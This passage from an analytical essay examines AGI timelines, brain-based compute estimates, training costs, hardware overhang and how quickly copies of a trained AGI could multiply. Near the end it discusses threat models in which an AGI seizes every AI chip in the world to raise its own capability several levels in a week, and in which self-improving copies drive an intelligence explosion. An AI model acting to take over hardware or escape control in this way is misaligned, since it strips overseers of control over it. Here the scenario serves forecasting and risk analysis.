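The real gap is therefore probably closer to five orders of magnitude than seven. The ratio depends on the amount of training material, so we still need to explain why people need so little.

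Byrnes offers little explanation beyond "different algorithms are different". That fits the evidence, but it doesn't identify the difference or give any reason to think the first AGI will learn the way people do.

Under the Chinchilla scaling rule, named after a language model from 2022, a developer with a fixed amount of computation gets the best results from about 20 training tokens per parameter. If each of the brain's 10^14 synapses counts as a parameter, a brain would need 2 × 10^15 pieces of experience to match that ratio. At ten pieces a second, that would take about 6 million years. Carl Shulman, a researcher who studies the long-term effects of AI, has suggested that evolution produced a large network with very little training because early humans didn't live long enough to train it more.

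Byrnes sees some truth in this but doubts that it is most of the answer, partly because he has a low estimate of the brain's memory. With his revised limit of 100 GB, or 10^11 one-byte parameters, the same rule gives a training time of about 6,000 years, a thousand times less but still far longer than a human lifetime. He also points out that people's skills tend to level off, which would be odd if their brains were so undertrained, and that a rule measured on transformers may not apply to the cortex.

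If Shulman is right, the column idea has a drawback. A large network can learn more from each example than a small one, so the brain's 10^14 synapses may help it learn quickly. A stand-in network with 600 times fewer parameters could take less computing to run but learn more slowly.

The remaining possibility is that evolution did much of the training in advance. A newborn's brain already has its layers, its long-range wiring and its drives, and Byrnes's ratio leaves out the computing that produced them. Evolution can't have specified each of the brain's 100 trillion synapses, because the human genome has about 3 billion letters of two bits each, or 750 MB, far too little to do so. But 750 MB is plenty for a very good learning algorithm, and that might be the part that takes the most computing to find.

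### Cotra's higher anchors

*Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines* describes the choice between Cotra's anchors in similar terms. The lifetime anchor assumes that intelligence comes mostly from learning during life, while the evolution anchor assumes that it comes mostly from the evolutionary search for a brain that could learn.

The evolution anchor counts all the computation done by animals' nervous systems since the first neurons. Cotra estimated this at 10^41 FLOP by multiplying about 10^16 seconds by 10^25 FLOP/s, the combined rate for all the animals alive at any one time. One Vera Rubin rack would take about 2 million times the age of the universe to do that much computation.

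She meant this as an upper limit. Evolution selected for survival rather than skill in engineering or mathematics, so a search aimed at intelligence should waste much less computing. But the figure could still be too low, because it counts only the computation inside the animals. Repeating the process would also require simulating the world they lived in, including weather, food and predators.

Her genome anchor is lower, at around 3 × 10^33 FLOP. According to CeSIA, a French centre for AI safety, it assumes that the system needs only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, but that they have to be found by a process like evolution. Finding out whether a change helped then takes something like a whole lifetime.

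Byrnes objects that the genome is more comparable to source code than to a network's parameters. Training adjusts parameters by trial and error, whereas programmers write code, usually with some idea of what it should do. A team that understood the brain's learning algorithm could write it as code without repeating any of evolution's search.

Cotra put most of her weight, 65%, on three anchors between these extremes. They assume a neural network with about the brain's processing power and estimate its training from the way existing networks improve with size. They differ in their "horizon length", which Epoch AI defines as the amount of data needed to tell whether a change made the system better or worse. Predicting the next word gives an answer at once, while running a company might take months to give one. Karnofsky's 10^30 FLOP comes from the short-horizon version, and even that would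 occupy a Vera Rubin rack for 275,000 years. (The forecasts based on these anchors underestimated how fast the effective computing available for AI would grow, according to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*)

The choice of anchor depends on what the builder already knows. Someone who has a working column-level model and its learning rule can reasonably start from the lifetime anchor, because the part that evolution did is finished. Someone who has neither must also count the computing needed to search for them. Human insight might greatly reduce that amount, but nobody can say by how much until someone has done the search.

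### Failed runs and experiments

Even developers who know roughly what they are building use most of their research computing for work other than the final training run. Denain and Wu compared three companies' spending on research computing with the estimated cost of the final training runs for their released models.

| Company | Spending on research computing | Share for final runs | Total per $1 of final runs |
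|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $10.40 |
| Z.ai, mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $8.10 |
| MiniMax, late 2024 to late 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $4.40 |

The rest went to experiments at various sizes, generating training data, and models that the companies never released. MiniMax's higher share depends heavily on a guess about its video models, and excluding those models, it would be about 12%.

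If the same proportions held for a brain-like AGI, a project with a 63-day final run on one Vera Rubin rack would take between nine months and almost two years in total. Denain and Wu caution that their shares measure money rather than FLOP, and that experiments keep processors less busy than final runs do. This hardly matters for a builder with one rack, because time when the processors are idle still counts toward the total.

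These companies were improving a design that already worked. A team inventing a new one might need many more experiments, while a team copying an existing design might need fewer. Denain and Wu looked for such a reduction in the two smaller companies, which can learn from the leaders, but found it only in MiniMax's figure, which is uncertain.

In his 2021 post, Byrnes guessed that one or two full-length runs might be enough after many smaller studies. He believed that GPT-3 had only one full run, because its developers had worked out the settings on smaller models. A failed run may not be entirely wasted, since a developer can often repair a partly trained system and continue training it.

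Large training runs also use processors that a company needs for its customers and experiments. According to Transformer, a run of 10^27 FLOP would probably have occupied around half of OpenAI's processors for three months, which You called "pretty irresponsible".

### Whether experience can be speeded up

Training on 20 years of experience in 63 days means processing it at about 115 times normal speed, unless many copies share the work. In 2021 Byrnes considered whether a computer could sustain such a pace. AlphaStar's training used 10^23 FLOP over 14 days. A run ten times as large would take 140 days on the same machines, and if it covered 30 years of experience, the system would process about 80 seconds of experience per second of real time.

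Byrnes worried most about communication. By AI Impacts' comparison, the supercomputers of 2015 couldn't pass signals around fast enough to simulate a brain even at normal speed. But that comparison doesn't account for most of the brain's connections being short. Byrnes imagined dividing a brain among 400 chips, each simulating a cube about 13.5 millimetres across. Most signals would then stay on one chip, and he calculated that the traffic between chips would be about a thousandth of AI Impacts' total. He warned that he was no expert on this kind of computing, but even if his estimate is well off, the traffic would still be far below that total.

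The training experience might be harder to speed up than the computer. Faster hardware can process books and recorded video and run simulated worlds faster, but a robot arm still needs time to pick up a cup, and people still answer questions at their own pace. If an AGI had to spend 30,000 hours handling real objects and talking to people, that alone would take nearly three and a half years, even if it trained day and night.

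Byrnes thinks this is very unlikely. He expects an AGI to learn almost everything from videos, books and virtual environments, with a little practice in the real world at the end. He argues that people who have spent their lives in the real world quickly learn to get around in virtual reality, so an AGI trained in virtual environments should be able to adapt quickly to the real world. That is reasonable for moving about and handling things, but an AGI can learn from a virtual world only what its programmers knew how to put into it.

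Professional judgment may be the hardest skill to train quickly. An engineer learns over years which designs crack, which suppliers are late and which clients change their minds. Simulating that experience would require a very good model of materials and people, so developers would probably train the system on records of past projects instead. Language models are already trained on such records, but judgment is still one of their weakest skills.

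## Judging whether it could be built within a year

Whether AGI could be built "within a year" depends on when the year starts. It could start today, in December 2026. It could start on the day someone discovers the method, which means knowing what a column does, how it learns and how to connect a million of them. Or it could start when a builder has a weak first system that can use language and solve some problems but couldn't hold down a job. People who say AGI could be built within a year usually count from the discovery, so they could be right even if nobody makes it for 20 years.

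### A sample calendar

The table gives an optimistic and a pessimistic duration for each piece of work, assuming the column version of the worked example. Waiting for the equipment adds no time to the totals because it can arrive while the programmers write the code.

| Work | Optimistic | Pessimistic | Still to do on which starting day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the algorithm | 3.5 years | 23.5 years | Today |
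| Writing a fast program | 2 months | 18 months | Today, discovery |
| Getting the equipment | 2 weeks | 9 months | Today, discovery |
| Small experiments, including failures | 3 months | 20 months | All three |
| A full-length training run that fails | None | 5.5 months | All three |
| A full-length training run that works | 2 weeks | 5.5 months | All three |
| Testing | 1 month | 6 months | All three |
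| **Total from today** | **4 years** | **28 years** | |
| **Total from the discovery** | **6.5 months** | **4.6 years** | |
| **Total from a first weak system** | **4.5 months** | **3.1 years** | |

The durations for finding the algorithm come from Byrnes, who guessed in mid-2025 that it would take 5 to 25 years. The 20 months of experiments comes from applying OpenAI's 2024 spending proportions to a 63-day final run on one rack. For a run of five and a half months, the same proportions give more than four years of experiments, so that builder would have to rent more racks. Byrnes expects a full training run to take a couple of weeks. The column version could train that quickly only if many copies could share what they learned. The remaining durations are guesses.

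Building it within a year of the discovery is possible if most things go well. The geometric mean of 6.5 months and 4.6 years is about 19 months. Counting from a first weak system, the corresponding midpoint is about 13 months. To finish within a year from today, someone would have to find the method by late May 2027, and all the later work would have to go at the optimistic pace.

Cheap hardware helps with some of this work. A builder who needs only part of a rack can rent it within days and run several experiments at once. One reader of Byrnes's 2025 argument estimated that 3 × 10^23 FLOP, roughly a human lifetime of brain computation, cost about $200,000 in 2025 and would cost about $30,000 five years later. A laboratory with $10 million could afford about 50 such runs at the 2025 price. Testing is harder to shorten. If a job takes a professional three months because a supplier has to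 deliver parts and a client has to approve the design, testing the system on that job also takes about three months, however fast the system runs.

### Whether enough hardware predicts a date

In 1988 Moravec estimated that a humanlike computer needed 10^13 operations a second. He expected a $10 million supercomputer to reach that speed before 2010 and a $1,000 PC to reach it by 2030. Yudkowsky (2021), in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, dates the supercomputer to 2008. Nvidia's GTX 1080 Ti, a $699 gaming card, passed 10^13 operations a second in 2017. Human-level AI didn't follow within a year of either machine.

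Yudkowsky presented Moravec as predicting human-level AI for about 2010, which several readers thought unfair. Christiano took the forecast to be for large effects from AI sometime between 2010 and 2030. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo skimmed the book and found that it predicted affordable hardware within 40 years and machines that surpass people in every important way within 50, or by 2038. The writer Gwern Branwen added that Moravec thought the research could properly begin only once the hardware existed. On this reading, Moravec may still be proved right, but he allowed far more than a year between the hardware and the AI.

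The futurist Ray Kurzweil also expected a gap between the hardware and human-level AI. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he predicted that $1,000 would buy 10^16 calculations a second by about 2020, that human-level AI would arrive in 2029, and that the Singularity would come in 2045. His hardware date was too early. Even with 8-bit arithmetic, the RTX 4090 of 2022 reaches only about a thirtieth of his figure. But 2029 looks much less outlandish now than it did in 2005, so he may have been roughly right about when human-level AI would arrive.

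Yudkowsky argued that forecasts of this kind can't work, because AGI becomes possible only when

computing available ≥ computing needed, given what researchers know

The left side follows a fairly steady trend. The right side falls as researchers learn more about how to build a mind, but nobody knows how high it is now or how fast their knowledge is growing. Not knowing just one of these is enough to ruin the forecast. In Yudkowsky's dialogue essay, an imaginary Moravec says that even two tenfold errors would shift his date by only about seven years. That would be true if the computing needed were fixed, but with 1988's knowledge it might have been astronomically large.

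Eight A100 processors, a 2020 design, can read memory fast enough for the column version. If the estimate for that version is right, enough hardware has been on sale for about six years, and the only thing missing is knowledge. Better hardware might make the search for that knowledge cheaper, but it provides no way to predict when the search will succeed.

Carl Shulman defended computing power as the best single guide to progress in AI. He pointed out that it had grown by many orders of magnitude, while the amount of human work on AI had grown by only a few. More computing power also helps researchers indirectly by letting them run more experiments. The mathematician Vanessa Kosoy doubted that computing power could explain so much of the progress. She asked whether chatbots like ELIZA, a simple program from the 1960s, could compete with GPT-3 on any amount of hardware.

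Christiano reported tests comparing the program that won the 1995 computer chess championship with a modern one. The modern program could have won that championship with about 50 times less computing, while modern hardware would have cut the cost by much more than a factor of 1,000. Better software mattered far more for reaching the standard of 2015, though, because the old programs couldn't make good use of so much extra computing. Someone building an AGI without the right algorithm could likewise have a big enough machine but a program that can't take advantage of it.

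### Why Cotra's forecast came out too late

Cotra's 2020 report put the median date for transformative AI at about 2050. Yudkowsky noted that this was 30 years away, a distance AI forecasters have often chosen. In 2022 Cotra moved her median to 2040. In a 2023 discussion she gave a median of 13 years, or about 2036, for AI that could do 99% of the jobs people then did entirely remotely.

Karnofsky replied to Yudkowsky that he valued Cotra's model mainly for putting bounds on the date. He thought it gave good reason to expect transformative AI this century, even if it couldn't identify the decade. That is a sensible use for a hardware model, but bounds that wide help little in judging whether a project will take one year or five.

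Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, later concluded that most of Cotra's inputs had held up fairly well, but that she had greatly underestimated how quickly better algorithms reduce the computing needed. According to Alexander, she rounded down the rate of progress from the only study available, which found that the computing needed to train an image classifier to a fixed standard halved about every 16 months. The rate of algorithmic progress is the right-hand side of Yudkowsky's inequality, the part he said nobody could estimate.

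One of Alexander's readers suspected that Cotra's date was partly due to social pressure, because a forecast of the 2050s sounded respectable in 2020. The reader noted that when Cotra revised the forecast, she listed about five changes, none of which was simply a faster rate of improvement in algorithms, so she had several ways to reach an earlier date the first time. Alexander had considered this explanation but found it less convincing after looking into the details.

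### Byrnes's case for a small team

Byrnes's 2025 argument is based on the brain rather than on a hardware trend. He thinks the cortex runs more or less one learning algorithm in about 100 million repeating units, and that this algorithm accounts for most of human intelligence. He argues that it can't be very complicated, because the human genome has only about 25,000 genes, which also have to specify the rest of the body. Evolution also had little time to change the brain after our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. Yet people with essentially the same brain design went on to invent farming, computers and rockets.

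People also learn new fields without anyone redesigning their brains. Someone operating an unfamiliar robot improves within hours. Byrnes expects an AGI to do the same, so its builders wouldn't need a separate research project for each profession. To get a language model to run a restaurant, an AI company might collect thousands of restaurant owners' emails or build a restaurant simulator, but people learn to run restaurants without either.

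From this he concludes that a small group could take a system from unimpressive to far beyond human ability. He guesses this would take 0 to 30 person-years of research over at most two years, so fifteen people could be enough. *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario from 2025 in which language models lead to superhuman AI, implies that the same progress would take millions of person-years.

Byrnes attributes this enormous difference to when the hard work comes. Language models become useful early because they imitate human writing, but then need a lot of work to get beyond it. A brain-like system would have to build its understanding from scratch. He compares it to AlphaZero, DeepMind's program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself. Getting such a program to the level of a skilled person takes a lot of work, but making it superhuman then takes little more. Most of the progress on a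 brain-like AGI would therefore happen before outsiders noticed anything impressive.

Byrnes also guesses that one gaming card would be enough to both train and run the system, and that training would take at most a thousandth of the computing used for GPT-4, which was about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. An RTX 4090 working at 40% of its 16-bit speed would need nearly ten years to perform a thousandth of that, or 2 × 10^22 FLOP, so training within a year would require either a much larger saving or more hardware. Ten H100 processors would take about two months. Byrnes expects researchers to use roughly that many, which is only slightly more than one ordinary AI server holds.

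### Objections to the small-team story

Some critics doubt that the new method would stay obscure for so long. They argue that someone would have a worse but still valuable version before anyone had a complete one. Investors would notice, large companies would join in, and the improvement would be spread over years of heavily funded work. Byrnes answers that language models already do so much that a new method would attract little money until it did something they couldn't. He also argues that progress would be gradual only if some obstacle kept an already impressive system from becoming superhuman despite hundreds of person-years of work, and he can't think of one.

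Reliability is one possible obstacle. Language models have been impressive for several years, but they still make mistakes that prevent them from doing a professional's whole job. Byrnes would attribute this to the wrong kind of algorithm. But he can't point to a brain-like system that avoids the problem, so his failure to think of an obstacle isn't strong evidence that none exists.

Another objection is that Mamba, RWKV and several other neural network designs work quite differently from the transformer but perform only about as well. One critic inferred that all of them face the same limit and that most improvement comes from scale, which leaves little room for a dramatically better algorithm. Another reader answered that the limit could come from the approach these designs share. This seems right, since they mostly learn by predicting text. The comparison gives little information about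 a system that learns in some other way, including whether anyone can build it.

A bigger problem is that researchers have studied the cortex for more than a century without finding its algorithm. Byrnes accepts that the dozens of theories about its layers disagree with one another, but he replies that some simple ideas come late, such as wheels on suitcases. Statisticians were confused about cause and effect for decades before Judea Pearl and others gave them a fairly simple framework. He adds that once someone understands the brain's algorithm in outline, 100,000 existing papers on the details will help fill the gaps quickly.

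That last reply is a good argument that the wait after the discovery would be short, but it gives no reason to expect the discovery soon. Similarly, the small genome suggests that the algorithm has a short description, but it can still take a very long time to find. Byrnes himself doubted in 2025 that anyone would get there in less than five years.

### AI systems that do AI research

Byrnes expects language models to contribute to the new method only as useful tools, like search engines. If the models can do the research themselves, the search for the algorithm might be much shorter than assumed in the calendar. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, November 2026) reports that on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, OpenAI's agents succeeded without help 46% of the time in October, up from 23% in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. OpenAI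 cautioned that its researchers may have changed which tasks they hand over, so better choices of tasks could account for some of the gain.

Success also varied with the type of work. *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that agents succeeded 79% of the time at watching training runs for problems, but only 25% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models. A builder with a million stand-in networks and too little memory bandwidth would need a lot of help with that kind of code.

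Neither figure measures whether agents can have new ideas. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that researchers at OpenAI still complained about their agents' judgment. The study sampled ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, and the researchers credited those ideas to people. They said OpenAI's coding agent had helped generate key insights about initial training for the next model, GPT-6.2 Astra. So agents have begun to contribute ideas, at least for improving a design that already works.

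An earlier OpenAI report from September, also called *Research acceleration* (2026), found that over the previous six months people had stepped in at least once during more than half of the agents' successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. High-level planning made up a tiny share of what the agents wrote. OpenAI said it had built a "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction. It hoped to have an automated AI researcher, still working under human supervision, by March 2028, which is 15 months away.

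The effect on the overall pace of progress is harder to measure. METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do, spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at 1.9 times their historical rate on clearly defined tasks. In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) notes that the figure ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the tests are analysed, and drops to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the speed-up to help from AI. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check this properly.

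If AI sped up the search for the cortex's algorithm by the same factor of 1.9, the optimistic estimate would fall from 3.5 years to about 22 months, and the pessimistic one from 23.5 years to about 12. Even the optimistic estimate would still be longer than a year. The real speedup would probably be smaller, because METR measured progress on tasks with clear answers, whereas someone looking for an unknown algorithm may have no useful score to improve until the algorithm nearly works.

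The speed-up could keep growing. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that a naive extrapolation from METR's result puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. At that point, AI systems would do the research that produces their own successors. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration over the next year.

There are two reasons to expect it to slow down anyway. *Does AI speed up research?* describes a model by METR's Tom Cunningham and Manish Shetty, which compares a research agent to a robot that quickly picks all the apples up to a certain height, including some that people had overlooked, but can't reach the rest. The other reason is that extra researchers help only if they can work at the same time. Epoch AI's *parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* argues that forecasts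 need to account for how quickly people learn to use growing research effort in parallel. In the sample calendar, for instance, a thousand agents could try a thousand small experiments together, but testing still has to wait for the full-length run to finish.

A column project would suit agents better than most AI research does if its experiments are small, because the agents would spend less time waiting for processors. But the agents might cost more than the machine. The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 of agent time a day in October at list prices. At that rate, twenty researchers would use $12 million of agent time in 250 days, about four times HSBC's estimate for a GB200 rack.

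### What forecasters expect now

Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, gave a provisional 65% chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026). Legg uses the term for an artificial agent that can do the kinds of cognitive tasks people can typically do. His co-founder Demis Hassabis expects AGI in two to three years, The Free Press Journal reported in *'It's Soon'* (2026). *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), from the Forecasting Research Institute, gives much later dates for a more demanding milestone. (Superforecasters are people with an unusually good record of predicting events.)

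| Forecaster | What has to exist | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Legg, November 2026 | An agent with typical human cognitive abilities | 65% before 2028 |
| Hassabis, October 2026 | A system with the full range of human cognitive abilities | Late 2028 to late 2029 |
| Expert panel, April and May 2026 | AI that beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median 2050, if it comes this century |
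| Superforecasters, April and May 2026 | The same | Median 2047, if it comes this century |

To test his definition, Hassabis has proposed asking whether a system trained only on what people knew in 1911 could work out general relativity, as Einstein did by 1915. This is close to the von Neumann standard that Byrnes used. Legg's standard is nearer to an ordinary person's abilities. The panel's milestone is demanding in another way, because it isn't reached while good professionals still beat AI in even one occupation.

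These definitions explain some of the 20-year gap, but probably not all of it. If an agent with typical human abilities arrived by 2028 and many copies of it could work on AI research, it would be surprising if it took another two decades to overtake the best accountants and lawyers. Legg and Hassabis see the newest systems more closely than most of the panel, but they also have a stake in those systems' success. The panel answered before the rapid progress of the second half of 2026.

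"Before 2028" leaves just under 13 months, so Legg is giving better than even odds that Minimal AGI will arrive within about a year. But none of the three forecasts depends on anyone understanding cortical columns. If Minimal AGI arrives in 2027, it will most likely come from a large company extending its existing models, and the cortex's algorithm may still not have been found.

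## How quickly such systems could multiply if one rack is enough

A trained AGI can be copied as a file, while each new engineer takes about 20 years to raise. In the column version of the worked example, the file is 160 GB, which even a home network can move in less than half an hour. Once one such system exists, the number of copies depends mostly on how many machines can run it.

### The argument from copying

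Loosemore and Goertzel built much of their case for an "intelligence explosion" on this difference. If one AGI becomes a world expert in some field, its owners can clone it and have a community of experts at once. The experts then improve the AGI's design and the hardware it runs on, so the next generation is better and more numerous. Loosemore and Goertzel thought this could continue until AI was making discoveries 100 to 1,000 times as fast as people do.

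How fast an AGI could multiply at first depends on how much hardware each copy needs. By one estimate, the world could build perhaps hundreds of top-class supercomputers with a massive effort, but probably not a million in a couple of years. An AGI that needed a supercomputer would therefore multiply slowly at first and speed up as hardware got cheaper, while one that ran on modest hardware would multiply at full speed from the start.

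They illustrated this with two possible first AGIs. One takes five years to double its intelligence, because it runs on expensive, unusual hardware whose owners move slowly. The other runs open-source software on ordinary machines and doubles in two months, because it needs only more hardware and a few changes to its program. Governments and companies would have time to adapt to the first but hardly any for the second.

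Loosemore and Goertzel give arguments for some of these steps. Supercomputers are clearly harder to duplicate than PCs. Loosemore and Goertzel also argue that slow experiments probably wouldn't hold the AGIs back. Laboratories complain that good researchers are scarce and expensive, not that experiments are slow, and it would be an odd coincidence if research had reached both limits at once. This argument is persuasive for a laboratory that gets twice as many researchers, but one that gets a thousand times as many could easily be limited by the speed of its experiments.

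Other steps are assumptions, including the existence of the AGI itself. No calculation supports the two-month figure, which also assumes that doubling the hardware roughly doubles the intelligence. Doubling the hardware doubles the number of experts, but a thousand clones share the same training and blind spots, so they may be much less useful than a thousand different people. If the software proved too hard to improve, Loosemore and Goertzel expected the AGIs to design faster hardware instead. But new chips take months or years to reach customers, which is too slow for a two-month doubling.

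### Counting the copies

Because AI chips come in many designs, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* compares each chip's 8-bit speed with that of Nvidia's H100. By that measure, companies had bought the equivalent of about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025 and had about 16 million running, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the total tripled during 2025 and that the capacity added each quarter has been growing about 2.5-fold a year. If that growth continued through 2026 and chips take about three months to install, around 40 million H100-equivalents are running now. Liang (2026) reported in the summer, in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*, that the 60 or so largest sites came to 12 million H100-equivalents, or 27% of the world's total. That implies a similar total of 44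 million, though some of those sites were still under construction.

One GB300 rack counts as about 180 H100s, so 40 million H100s equal about 220,000 racks. This conversion compares arithmetic speed, although memory bandwidth would limit most of the systems in the worked example. It is still good enough here because the H100 and the processors in a GB300 rack can read about the same number of bytes from memory per operation.

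OpenAI's data centres had 1.9 gigawatts of power for 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer*. That is 1.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, including cooling and other equipment. At that rate, the world's stock of H100-equivalents would draw about 45 gigawatts.

| Hardware for one copy | Copies on all the world's AI chips | Copies on a tenth of them | Power per copy |
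|---|---|---|---|
| The memory bandwidth of one RTX 4090 PC | 130 million | 13 million | 0.35 kW |
| One network per column (two processors) | 8 million | 800,000 | 5.6 kW |
| One GB300 rack | 220,000 | 22,000 | 200 kW |
| A thousand GB300 racks | 220 | 22 | 200 MW |

The last row agrees well with Loosemore and Goertzel's guess of hundreds of supercomputers. The first row leaves out the gaming PCs people already own.

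The table assumes that every copy keeps learning and so needs its own parameters. Many times more copies could run if they stopped learning, but they would know only what the original knew when it was copied.

### Chips that already have work to do

Almost none of these chips are idle. Epoch AI estimated that the five best-equipped AI developers used less than half of the world's capacity at the end of 2025. Much of the rest went to smaller AI companies, image and video generators, scientific models, and social media recommendation systems. Sevilla (2026) found in *Is a compute crunch coming?* that demand for tokens was growing much faster than the capacity to supply them.

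The column for a tenth of the chips roughly allows for this. The fraction comes from *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*, in which Jacob Cannell guessed that about 10% of high-end graphics processors were available to rent. A large company that invented the AGI itself could do better by taking chips from its own customers and experiments. OpenAI's 1.7 million H100-equivalents would have made about 9,400 racks at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI expected its computing power to grow about fourfold in 2026.

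Everyone else would have to outbid the chips' present users. At $1.50 to $3.00 an hour for each H100, the rate Denain and Wu assumed for a similar chip, a rack costs $270 to $540 an hour. That is several times the $60 an hour that the earlier cost example allowed for a professional. An AGI that filled a rack and worked like an ordinary professional at ordinary speed would lose money, so few copies would run. One at von Neumann's level might easily be worth the price. The column version would cost only $7.50 to $15 an hour, so its owners could afford to outbid many of the present users. A small AGI would therefore multiply faster, because more copies would fit on the same chips and more of them would be worth running.

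After that, growth depends on chip factories. Broadcom shipped Google chips equivalent to 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, or about 11,000 racks' worth from one supplier. If new capacity keeps growing as it has, the world will have a million racks' worth of AI chips around the autumn of 2028. The claim "not a million in a couple of years" may therefore be wrong for an AGI that fits in one rack, if it took over every AI chip in the world, but it is still safe for an AGI that needs a thousand racks.

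### Whether the overhang is already too large

A hardware overhang is a stock of existing computers large enough to run many copies of a new kind of AI as soon as someone invents it. The stock grows every year, so some people conclude that inventing AGI early would be safer. Byrnes quotes a 2023 remark by OpenAI's Sam Altman that shorter timelines would probably bring a slower takeoff "due to less of a compute overhang". With fewer chips in fewer hands, AGI would spread more slowly and governments could coordinate more easily.

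Byrnes thinks it is far too late for this argument. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, he pointed out that Nvidia had apparently sold 130,000 RTX 4090 cards by early 2023, mostly to people with gaming PCs. If one card can run an AGI, the hardware overhang was already enormous, and a few more years of chip sales would make little difference.

Byrnes is right if an AGI fits on a PC, but the date still matters a lot if it needs a thousand racks. The chips sold by the end of 2024 were enough for about 37 machines of that size, compared with about 220 today, and a government could supervise 37 much more easily. If one rack is enough, the number has grown from about 37,000 to 220,000 over the same period. The extra copies would certainly speed up research, but 37,000 tireless researchers are probably already more than any AI company employs, so Byrnes's conclusion mostly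 holds for a rack as well.

### Whether the copies could quickly improve themselves

Yudkowsky thinks the brain is poorly engineered. He estimates that it uses about half a million times the minimum energy that physics allows for its computation. He therefore expects an AGI to find ways to do the same work on far less hardware, which would leave room for more copies.

Cannell disagrees because he thinks the brain is close to a practical limit, where improving one quality much would make another worse. By his figures, it performs 10^14 synaptic operations a second on 10 watts, which is 10^-13 joules each. A millionfold saving would leave 10^-19 joules, too little for an ordinary circuit to do a synapse's work reliably. Reversible computers, which avoid erasing information, might work with that little energy, but he expects them to be larger, slower or more prone to errors.

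He makes a similar case about software. Over half a billion years, evolution repeatedly produced similar designs for nervous systems, which AI researchers have since rediscovered. He therefore doubts that there is a completely different design, thousands of times more efficient, for an AGI to find. He compares this to video games, where programmers soon learned to get nearly everything out of each new machine, and even a clever engineer is unlikely to get a modern game engine running on a 1970s Atari console.

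The remaining option is to take over more hardware. Cannell estimated that, when he wrote, the world had under a million high-end graphics processors, which together could do about 10^26 FLOP a day. He assumed that training a human-level AGI takes 10^24 to 10^26 FLOP and that each further level of ability takes ten times as much as the last, though he doesn't say how much cleverer each level is. An AGI that seized every processor might then rise three levels in a week at the low figure, and not quite one at the high figure. He thought even this unlikely, partly because it would require efficient training on processors scattered around the world.

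The pool has since grown about 40-fold, and the same calculation now gives two to four levels in a week. A tenth of the chips would give one to three. Cannell expected more hardware to shift his estimates, but he also thought each year of ordinary progress would make people and their AI tools harder to overtake.

#### Energy and software

A rack's electricity costs less than a tenth of its rent, so an AGI could waste a great deal of energy and still cover its costs. Energy, which is mostly what Yudkowsky and Cannell argue about, affects the total number of copies more than the cost of each, because running more copies would require building more power stations.

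Cannell's premise is that the brain is nearly as efficient a learner as anything can be. Grok 4's training used about 800 times as much computation as a human lifetime at Carlsmith's central figure, without producing a human-level AGI, so today's AI must be hundreds of times less efficient than the brain. If the first AGI is built in a similar way, its software could improve a great deal before it reached Cannell's limit. A column-based AGI that already learned as efficiently as a brain would have much less to gain. So if Cannell is right, the small AGI in the one-rack claim could multiply quickly but might not improve much, while a large, inefficient AGI would start with few copies and have more room to shrink.

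Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) give much higher ceilings in *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?*, a paper written for the research group Forethought. They measure progress in "effective compute", which treats halving the computation a program needs as equivalent to doubling the hardware.

| What improves | Room left, in orders of magnitude | Main reasoning |
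|---|---|---|
| Software | About 13, with a range of 9 to 17 | AI learns less efficiently than people, and people learn less efficiently than they might |
| Chip technology | 2 with present methods, about 6 in all | Landauer's limit on the energy for erasing information |
| Chip production | 5 on Earth, 9 more in space | A larger share of electricity for AI, and far more solar power |

The software figure matters most for a fast explosion, since chip factories and solar farms take years to build, but it is also the least well supported. Davidson and colleagues got the first five orders of magnitude by assuming that GPT-6 would take 10^29 FLOP to train, compared with 10^24 for a human lifetime. GPT-6 models now exist, and if their training took several times 10^27, as the largest runs of late 2026 probably did, the total drops by one or two orders of magnitude. The other 4 to 12 come from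 a separate estimate of how much an AI's data and algorithms could improve on a person's education and brain. Some of the reasons for that estimate are good, such as how little of their lives people spend studying, but they don't lead to a particular number.

These are also upper limits, and they don't show how quickly progress would reach them. The paper sets aside regulation and other human constraints, and it acknowledges that progress could slow long before it reached a physical limit. But even a hundredth of the gain that Cannell considers implausible would change the table of copies. If better software cut the hardware for one copy from a rack to a single processor, the 220,000 copies would become 16 million without anyone making another chip.

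### Rules that count computation or chips

Two laws in force in late 2026 use training computation to decide which AI models need the closest oversight. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. California's SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. Keep the Future Human, a policy proposal, would have the United States register every training run above 10^25 FLOP. A 2023 US executive order, since rescinded, set its threshold at 10^26.

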